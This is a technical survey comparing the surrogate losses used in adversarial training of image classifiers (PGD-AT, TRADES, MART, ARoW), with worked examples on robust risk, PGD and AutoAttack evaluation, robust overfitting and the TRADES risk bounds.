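# Surrogate losses for robust risk in adversarial training: PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and ARoW compared

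## Robust risk and why it needs a surrogate

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to give an input the same label after small, deliberately chosen changes. Ordinary training gives no such protection. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, cite a typical drop in accuracy from about 96% on clean images to almost zero on images that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice.

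The remedy is to attack the network during training and train it on the altered images. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Early versions used single-step attacks, and the resulting networks still failed against multi-step attacks. PGD-AT (2017) trained on multi-step attacks and became the standard baseline. TRADES (2019), MART (2020) and ARoW (2023) keep the multi-step attack and change the loss, the function that training lowers.

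PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and ARoW all aim to reduce the robust risk. They cannot minimise it directly, so each minimises a differentiable surrogate loss instead. The choice of surrogate determines which training examples receive the most emphasis.

### The quantity to reduce

For an input x, a network with weights θ computes one score per class, the logits z_1, …, z_C. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

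p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label F(x) is the class with the highest probability. For example, if the classes cat, dog and deer have logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the label is cat.

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to x but that the model mislabels. The usual measure of closeness is the largest change to any single colour value, and the attack radius ε caps that change. B(x, ε) is the set of all inputs within ε of x. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual radius for it is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. An image has 3,072 colour values and each can take 17 levels, so B(x, ε) holds about 10^3780 images, far too many to check one by one.

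The robust risk is the probability that at least one of those images fools the classifier:

R_rob(θ) = E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of 1{F(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here y is the true class, E is the average over the data, and 1{…}, the 0-1 error, equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A single successful perturbation makes the maximum 1, so the input counts as an error even if every other perturbation fails. B(x, ε) includes the clean input, so the robust risk can never be lower than the natural risk, which is the probability of a wrong label on the clean input. TRADES builds on the difference between the two, called the boundary risk.

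### From the 0-1 error to cross-entropy

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The 0-1 error gives gradient descent no direction to follow because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of the correct class, cat, from 0.70 to 0.71, the predicted label is still cat and the error is still 0. The error can change only where the most probable class changes, and its derivative is undefined at those jumps.

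Better optimisers would not rescue it either. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that minimising the robust 0-1 error is NP-hard in general even at ε = 0, that is, with no attacker at all. (For NP-hard problems nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time.)

Ordinary training has the same difficulty and gets round it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

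CE(p(x), y) = −log p_y(x) = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

With natural logarithms, the photograph of the cat has a cross-entropy of 0.36 at a probability of 0.70 and 0.34 at 0.71, so the loss reflects the small improvement. The derivative with respect to each logit is p_k for every wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true one. At a probability of 0.70, the derivatives are −0.30 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for deer, so a gradient descent step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. As p_y approaches 1, all these derivatives shrink towards zero. This is convenient in training, because examples the network already classifies well have little effect on the weights, but it causes problems when attacking the network, as explained below.

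Cross-entropy also puts an upper bound on the error it replaces. When a network predicts the wrong label, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so p_y is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. An average cross-entropy of 0.069 therefore means that at most 10% of predictions are wrong. However, a network that gets every label right by a thin margin can still have a high cross-entropy.

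### Two places for a surrogate

Putting a differentiable loss ℓ in place of the 0-1 error turns the robust risk into a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ(x′, y; θ) ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max problem the basis of adversarial training. For each batch, training first holds the weights fixed and searches for the attacked inputs with the highest loss (the inner maximisation), then holds those inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them (the outer minimisation).

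The outer minimisation and the inner maximisation each need a differentiable surrogate, and the two need not be the same. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) derive MART by writing the risk in terms of 0-1 errors, then choosing surrogates for the outer minimisation, and then choosing another for the inner maximisation. TRADES and MART use different surrogates in both the minimisation and the maximisation, which is easy to miss when one reads only the formula for the training loss.

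Adversarial training updates the weights as though the attacked input were fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem implies that this is valid if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues concede this and rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

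The two approximations err in opposite directions. Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the 0-1 error at any given input, while an imperfect attack underestimates the maximum loss over perturbed inputs. A low training loss can therefore mean either that the network resists perturbations or only that the attack failed to find the ones that raise the loss.

### The PGD attack

The standard method for the inner maximisation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, performs gradient ascent on the loss. Each step moves the input in the direction that increases the loss, then projects it back inside the attack radius if it has left.

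x^(m+1) = Π [ x^(m) + η · sign( ∇ℓ(x^(m)) ) ]

The gradient ∇ℓ is now with respect to the colour values of the image, since the weights stay fixed. The update uses only the sign of each component, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size η. This suits a limit that applies to each colour value separately, because if the loss were linear, the best attack would move every value as far as allowed in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range of the image.

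Suppose a colour value is originally 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and the random start moves it to 103. With ε at 8 levels and η at 2, three upward steps would take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would bring the last value back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again.

Yang and colleagues train with settings that are now usual on CIFAR-10: a radius of ε = 8/255, a step size of η = 2/255 and 10 steps from a random start. Ten steps can change a pixel by up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. In older work, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of the same size, and Zhang and colleagues took 10 steps of 0.007 at a radius of 0.031. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computing time as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

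The loss has many local maxima inside B(x, ε), and PGD climbs to whichever is nearest, so it may miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the starting point has little effect on the loss PGD reaches. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out a rare, much higher maximum that gradient steps seldom reach.

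### The KL divergence

Cross-entropy compares a prediction with the true class. TRADES, MART and ARoW also compare two predictions with each other, the one on the clean input and the one on the attacked input. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) = Σ_k p_k(x) · log( p_k(x) / p_k(x′) )

Suppose an attack changes the probabilities for the cat photograph from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), changing the predicted label to dog. The cat term is 0.70 · log(0.70/0.40) = 0.39, and the dog term is 0.20 · log(0.20/0.50) = −0.18. The deer term is zero because its probability is unchanged. The terms add up to a divergence of 0.21. Swapping the two vectors gives 0.23, so the order matters. All three methods put the clean prediction first.

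The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Its formula doesn't include the true class, so the divergence is 0.21 whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. It therefore measures the stability of the predictions but not their correctness.

The attack can also maximize the KL divergence. At the clean input, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and an attack that started there would not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the attack from the clean input plus a little random noise.

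### Measuring robustness

Testing a trained network also means solving the inner maximisation, now on test images. Accuracy under PGD-20 is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after 20 steps of PGD. True robust accuracy counts only the images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation in B(x, ε), so accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can only lower. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

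Taking more steps does not help if the gradient is uninformative. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist, but attacks that follow the gradient do not find them. This can happen because the derivatives of cross-entropy shrink. If all the classifier's logits are multiplied by 100, the three logits of the example become 195, 69 and 0. The order of the classes stays the same for every input, so the classifier gives the same labels as before and is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of dog is now about 10^−55, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of cat rounds to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes and PGD stops moving the input.

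*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the defence's gradient was zero and PGD made no progress, but dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the person running the test:

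- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them, restarting from the best point so far, when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same scheme on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this divides the gap between the true class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with a minus sign in front. In the cat example the result is −0.65, before and after multiplying the logits by 100. The targeted version aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
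- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again towards nine classes, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within ε.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, reads off the network's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The first three run for 100 iterations each. An input counts as robust only if none of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

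Part of the difference comes from the surrogate loss that the attack maximizes. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity give 2026 figures for a single CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 70.3% when APGD maximized the cross-entropy, 68.2% with the untargeted difference of logits ratio and 67.3% with the targeted version.

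If a gradient-free attack succeeds where PGD fails, that is a sign of gradient masking. Square Attack uses less information than PGD, so it should do worse on a model without gradient masking. On the PGD-AT model that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left 53.1% of the images correctly classified and APGD-CE left 44.8%. When Square Attack does better instead, gradient masking is the likely cause. Melis, Scionis and colleagues found in *Less is More?* that FAB and Square added almost nothing to the first two attacks on three ordinary robust models, whereas Square raised the success rate by about ten points on a model that relied on obscured gradients. A model that shows no sign of masking may still fall to an attack nobody has tried, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

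### The four losses in one notation

In the table, x is the clean input, x′ is the attacked input that PGD returns, y is the true class and λ is the weight that multiplies the penalty (Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ). CE_α is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which spreads a share α of the target evenly over all classes. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others.

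| Method | Training loss for one example | Function the attack climbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | −log p_y(x′) | cross-entropy |
| TRADES | −log p_y(x) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) | KL divergence |
| MART | −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)) | cross-entropy |
| ARoW | CE_α(p(x), y) + 2λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x′)) | KL divergence or cross-entropy |

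## PGD-AT: train on the attacked input alone

PGD-AT minimises the cross-entropy at the attacked input and adds nothing to it. For n training images, with x_i′ the input that PGD returns for x_i, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i′)

Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks, and Mądry and colleagues objected that it was unclear what these defences guaranteed. They proposed fixing the set of allowed perturbations, then training against the worst one in it. If the loss is small at the worst perturbation, it is small everywhere in B(x, ε), so no attack within that radius can succeed, even one not yet invented.

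On this view, the loss needs no separate term for clean accuracy, because the clean image belongs to B(x, ε) and its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. If the worst-case cross-entropy for the photograph of the cat is 0.5, the probability of cat is at least about 0.61 on the clean image and every allowed variant. A penalty on unstable predictions would also be redundant, since the predicted label stays cat as long as cat has more than half the probability.

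### What a small loss guarantees

The cross-entropy of a wrong label is at least ln 2, or 0.69, so at any input

1{F(x′) ≠ y} ≤ CE(p(x′), y) / ln 2

The inequality holds at every x′ in B(x, ε), so it also holds between the two maxima, and averaging over the data gives

R_rob(θ) ≤ (1/ln 2) · E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of CE(p(x′), y) ]

An average worst-case loss of 0.10 thus means that the robust risk is at most 14%. The bound reaches 100% at a loss of 0.69 and is useless from there on. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30, more than three times that threshold. Zhang and colleagues complain that theory offers little assurance that such surrogates are tight. The bound also requires the true maximum loss, which PGD may not find.

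*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11 and the other nine classes with about 0.099 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation, although only the second causes a misclassification.

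Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate voids all guarantees on the trained classifier's robustness seems too strong. The worst-case loss in the example is 2.21, well above 0.69, so the bound still allows for an error on this image. The example does show that PGD-AT may update the classifier on a perturbation that does no harm, and that lowering a loose bound doesn't necessarily lower the robust risk.

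### The training loop

Each update of the weights takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images, often 128.
2. Move each image to a random point within the attack radius and run PGD on the cross-entropy, with the weights fixed.
3. Average the cross-entropy over the attacked images and compute its gradient with respect to the weights, treating those images as constants.
4. Move the weights a small step against the gradient, then discard the attacked images.

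Mądry and colleagues use one random start per image and see no benefit in using more, because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data.

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies the third step under certain conditions. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on the image x + δ, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g over all allowed δ. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of images), that g is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then

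φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in Δ*(θ) of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ)

where Δ*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, δ*, then φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), which is what the third step computes.

A one-dimensional example shows why the attack's dependence on the weights can be ignored. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with δ between −10 and 10. For θ = 3, the best attack is δ = 3 and the loss is 4.5. If θ falls to 2.9 and the attack stays at 3, the loss falls to 4.2. The best attack is now δ = 2.9, which gives a loss of 4.205. The difference is only 0.005 because a small change in δ hardly affects the loss near its maximum.

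### Where real training departs from the theorem

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary from the theorem, that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The corollary can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step t(−1, −2) lowers the first loss by 5t and raises the second by 3t, so the maximum loss rises. Decreasing only the first weight would have lowered both losses, but finding that direction requires knowing both perturbations.

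Exact ties may be rare, but kinks in the loss and local maxima are common. The kinks come from units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should never hit them. They also argue that any local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The update then makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found, though not necessarily against the worst one.

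Ten steps of PGD may not reach even a local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal attack can yield a useless update direction, and gives an example in which the computed gradient is zero and training stalls.

PGD-AT works despite these problems. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, that combines several maximisers. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the values inside a network). They acknowledge that current theory can't explain this. Cevher (2023) covers the same counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* and remarks that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

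### The CIFAR-10 experiments and network capacity

Mądry and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet, a standard design for image networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. They trained each version separately on clean images, on images attacked with one gradient step, and on images attacked with 7 PGD steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255.

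| Network | Training images | Clean | One step | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | clean | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple | one step | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | clean | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | one step | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Single-step training failed completely against PGD. Both networks were more accurate on the single-step images than on clean ones, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the attack. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which can happen because a single-step attack produces a narrow range of images.

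PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. Widening the PGD-trained network raised accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images but only 2.1 under PGD-20, so on CIFAR-10 the extra capacity mostly recovered clean accuracy.

The effect was stronger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Very small networks that could learn the digits from clean images predicted the same class for every input when trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that robust training needs more capacity because a simple boundary that separates the training points may still cut through the boxes of radius ε around them. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports that robust accuracy depends on capacity and architecture much more than standard accuracy does.

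### Balance and weighting

PGD-AT has no coefficient for trading robustness against accuracy. A user willing to give up a little robustness to recover some of those 7.9 points could reduce ε, but that also changes the attack the network learns to withstand. This isn't a problem for a user who expects an attack on every input, because clean accuracy then has no value of its own. But most classifiers see mainly ordinary inputs, so TRADES adds a penalty weight to control the balance.

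PGD-AT gives every example's loss the same coefficient, 1/n, but hard examples still have more influence on the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true logit is p_y − 1, so its magnitude is sixteen times as large for an attacked image whose true class has a probability of 0.20 as for one at 0.95. When critics object that PGD-AT treats all examples equally, the dispute is therefore about whether hard examples need more emphasis than cross-entropy already gives them.

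GAIR-AT, a modification of PGD-AT that Yang and colleagues review, gives more weight to images that the network mislabels after fewer PGD steps. With a 10-step attack, an image that is mislabeled from the start gets a weight of almost 1, one first mislabeled at step 5 gets 0.5, and one still labeled correctly after all ten steps gets almost 0. MART and ARoW put their extra weight on the KL penalty instead.

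PGD-AT also uses the same attack radius for every image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that varying the perturbation strength for training images near the decision boundary barely affected robustness. If so, the full radius may be unnecessary for some of those images.

### Robust overfitting

PGD-AT can lose robust accuracy on test images if training runs too long. Mądry and colleagues had taken the steady fall of the loss on attacked training images as a sign that the optimisation worked. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and also tracked robust accuracy on test images. They trained a wide ResNet for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first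 cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so it did not reveal the decline. A weak training attack cannot explain the decline, because Rice and colleagues used the same attack on training and test images. They found the pattern on every dataset they tried, with losses of 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly reduced the peak robust accuracy without preventing the decline.

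The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had reported about 57% robust accuracy for TRADES, against at most about 47% for earlier defences, but Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES result depended on stopping soon after the first cut in the learning rate. In their reproduction, TRADES peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. When they stopped PGD-AT early, using the same architecture and PGD-20 attack as Zhang and colleagues, it reached 57.7%. Most of the apparent ten-point advance therefore did not come from the new loss.

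Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, which could have inflated their reported robust accuracy. To check this, they trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and chose the epoch using 1,000 images set aside from the training data. Robust accuracy was 53.1%, against 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points.

Other standard remedies did no better on the same network. When trained to the end, the network reached 44.8% with a tuned penalty on large weights, 50.9% with mixup (training on blends of two images) and 51.2% with cutout (masking a patch of each image). Only extra data clearly helped. Early stopping combined with 500,000 additional images, labelled by another classifier, gave 59.8%. Larger networks had higher peaks but still declined afterwards.

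The cause of the decline is less clear. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is mild at a radius of 2/255 and more severe at larger ones. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the cross-entropy on attacked test images deteriorates much more than the error rate does. In their ResNet-18, the cross-entropy reached about 4, worse than the 2.30 of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Most of this came from images that the network already misclassified, where growing confidence in the wrong class raises the loss without adding errors. The surrogate loss therefore no longer tracked the robust risk, and the upper bound it gave was too loose to constrain that risk.

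Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate loss used in the attack. Their method, BETA-AT, still trains on cross-entropy, but its attack tries each wrong class in turn and maximises the gap between that class's logit and the true one. In the results Cevher presents, where both methods use ten attack steps, PGD-AT's accuracy under PGD-40 fell from 45.9% at its best to 39.5% at the end of training, while BETA-AT's fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. This is good evidence that the choice of attack matters, though BETA-AT also runs nine attacks per image instead of one, and its best accuracy was no higher than that of PGD-AT with early stopping.

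## TRADES: separate accuracy from stability

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) has an adjustable balance between accuracy and stability, which PGD-AT lacks. One term of its loss lowers the error on the clean input, and the other, multiplied by the penalty weight λ, penalizes changes in the prediction under attack. Zhang and colleagues derive this loss from an identity about the robust risk.

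### Splitting the robust risk

The TRADES theory covers two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The network computes one score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. The product y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct.

An input counts towards the robust risk if any x′ in B(x, ε) gets the wrong label. This can happen in two ways:

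- The clean input already has the wrong label. The probability of this is the natural risk.
- The clean input has the correct label, but some x′ within ε of it has the other label. The input then lies within ε of the decision boundary. The probability of this is the boundary risk.

No input falls under both descriptions, and every robust error falls under one of them, so the probabilities add up:

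R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

The identity is exact for every classifier and distribution, and the same argument works with ten classes. The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural risk of 12.7% and, judging by PGD-20, a boundary risk of at least 41.5%. Most of its robust errors are therefore on images that it labels correctly when they are not attacked.

The split lets us weight the two parts separately, as R_nat + w·R_bdy. If an attacker alters a share w of all inputs, this sum equals the expected error rate. It is the robust risk at w = 1 and the clean error rate at w = 0.

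### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. They cut the interval into strips of width ε whose true class alternates between negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, points from 0 to 0.1 are negative, points from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on for ten strips.

The Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at each point, makes no natural errors here. But every point is within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always change its prediction. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its output.

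| Classifier | Natural risk | Boundary risk | Robust risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The weighted sum is w for the Bayes classifier and 1/2 for the all-positive one. The Bayes classifier is therefore better when the attacker reaches fewer than half of the inputs.

In this example, however, moving a point from 0.25 to 0.35 changes its true class along with the prediction. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that image attacks use changes people can't see. Such changes don't alter the true class, so a human viewer is both accurate and robust. They attribute the trade-off to limited training data instead. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the labelled training set grows.

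They also use linear regression in three dimensions to show that correct extra data can increase error. In their example, the first two true coefficients are 1 and 0. A single training point, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third coefficient, so a learner that fits the data with the smallest possible coefficients sets the first two to 0. Adding the point (1, 1, 0), with its correct target value of 1, changes them both to 0.5. This reduces the error in the first coefficient from 1 to 0.5 but raises the error in the second from 0 to 0.5. The average squared error goes up if the variance of the inputs along the second direction is more than three times that along the first.

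The identity holds for any distribution, so the objection doesn't affect it. But the objection does mean the strips can't establish that robust image classifiers must lose accuracy. In practice they usually lose some. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the trade-off as known, and attributes part of it to methods that restrict the model's flexibility.

### Classification-calibrated losses

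Both risks in the identity use the 0-1 loss, so training needs a surrogate for each. Zhang and colleagues use a function φ of the margin and require it to be classification-calibrated. They take this condition from *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006).

Take one input whose class is positive with probability η. If the network gives it the score α, the expected surrogate loss is

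C_η(α) = η · φ(α) + (1 − η) · φ(−α)

Let H(η) be the lowest value of C_η over all scores, and let H⁻(η) be the lowest value over scores that are zero or whose sign disagrees with the more probable class. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2.

The logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^(−α)), is two-class cross-entropy measured in bits. For η = 0.7, the expected loss is lowest at α = 0.85, where it is 0.88. If the score is not positive, the lowest expected loss is 1, at α = 0. For every other η ≠ 1/2, the lowest expected loss is also higher when the score lacks the correct sign, so the logistic loss is calibrated.

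Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. A convex loss that always falls as the margin grows can still be uncalibrated if it has a kink at zero. Their example equals e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. At η = 0.4, the negative class is more probable, but the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly zero, which doesn't indicate which class to predict.

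Calibration also yields a numerical bound. Define ψ(t) as the largest convex function that never exceeds H⁻((1+t)/2) − H((1+t)/2). Then

ψ( R_nat(f) − R*_nat ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ

where R_φ is the average surrogate loss and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier can reach. The proof looks at the inputs where f has the wrong sign. Each contributes |2η − 1| to the excess error on the left. At the same input, the surrogate loss exceeds its minimum by at least H⁻(η) − H(η), which is at least ψ(|2η − 1|). Averaging over the inputs gives the result, because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0.

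The strength of the bound depends on φ. For the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), ψ(t) = t, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 1 percentage point of excess error. For the logistic loss, the same excess loss allows about 12 points.

### The upper and lower bounds

The main theorem combines this inequality with the risk identity. For any classifier, any distribution, any constant c > 0 and any nonnegative calibrated φ with φ(0) ≥ 1,

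R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ( c · f(x) · f(x′) ) ]

The proof takes three steps:

1. By the identity, the left side equals (R_nat(f) − R*_nat) + R_bdy(f).
2. The inequality of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the part in brackets by ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ).
3. The boundary risk is at most the probability that x lies within ε of the decision boundary, whether or not its clean label is correct. In that case some x′ makes the product f(x)·f(x′) negative. Since φ is at least 1 wherever the product is negative, its average maximum is at least that probability.

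Only the first term of the bound uses the label y. The second compares the network's score on the clean input with its score on the attacked one. Any positive c is allowed because multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of the product of the two scores, but the choice of c affects how tight the bound is. If the scores are 2 and 1, the prediction is stable and the 0-1 error is zero. The logistic loss is 0.18 at c = 1 and less than 0.0001 at c = 5. If the scores are 2 and −1, the predicted label changes, and the loss is 3.1 at c = 1 and 14.4 at c = 5. A large c therefore suits a network whose predictions seldom change.

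The third step introduces some slack because the boundary risk counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly before perturbation, while the penalty also covers inputs that it misclassifies.

Zhang and colleagues add a matching lower bound. If φ falls to zero for large margins, then for any t between 0 and 1 and any tolerance ξ > 0 there are a distribution, a classifier and a constant c for which R_rob(f) − R*_nat = t and

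R_φ(f) − R*_φ ≤ ψ( t − E [ max φ( c · f(x) · f(x′) ) ] ) + ξ

Rearranging the upper bound shows that the left side is at least the ψ term, so the two agree to within ξ. No tighter bound of this form can hold for every distribution and classifier.

This is a worst-case statement, and the proof uses a narrow example in which the distribution has only two points and the classifier labels both negative. The boundary risk is therefore zero, all of the excess comes from natural errors, and a large c makes the penalty negligible. The proof gives no example in which the penalty closely matches a substantial boundary risk.

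The empirical check is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the hinge loss to tell handwritten 1s from 3s at ε = 0.1, and estimated both sides of the upper bound. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, a gap they describe as very small. But robust accuracy was between 99.3% and 99.4%, so the left side was itself only about 0.006, and the bound was roughly twice that.

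### From the theorem to the training loss

For two classes, the theorem suggests minimising φ(y·f(x)) plus the largest φ(c·f(x)·f(x′)). Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ because it is awkward to implement, and let the penalty weight make up for it. For more classes they replace φ with a multi-class loss and put the constant in front of the penalty, a step that the two-class theorem doesn't cover. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, write out the result, in which the penalty is a KL divergence:

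−log p_y(x) + λ · max over x′ in B(x, ε) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which is 0.80 for the cat photograph with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The entropy doesn't depend on x′, so the best attack is the same for the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

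If the attack changes the cat's probabilities to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the first term is 0.36 and the KL divergence is 0.21. With λ = 6 the total is about 1.6, and more than three quarters of it comes from the penalty. The PGD-AT loss on the same attacked image would be 0.92.

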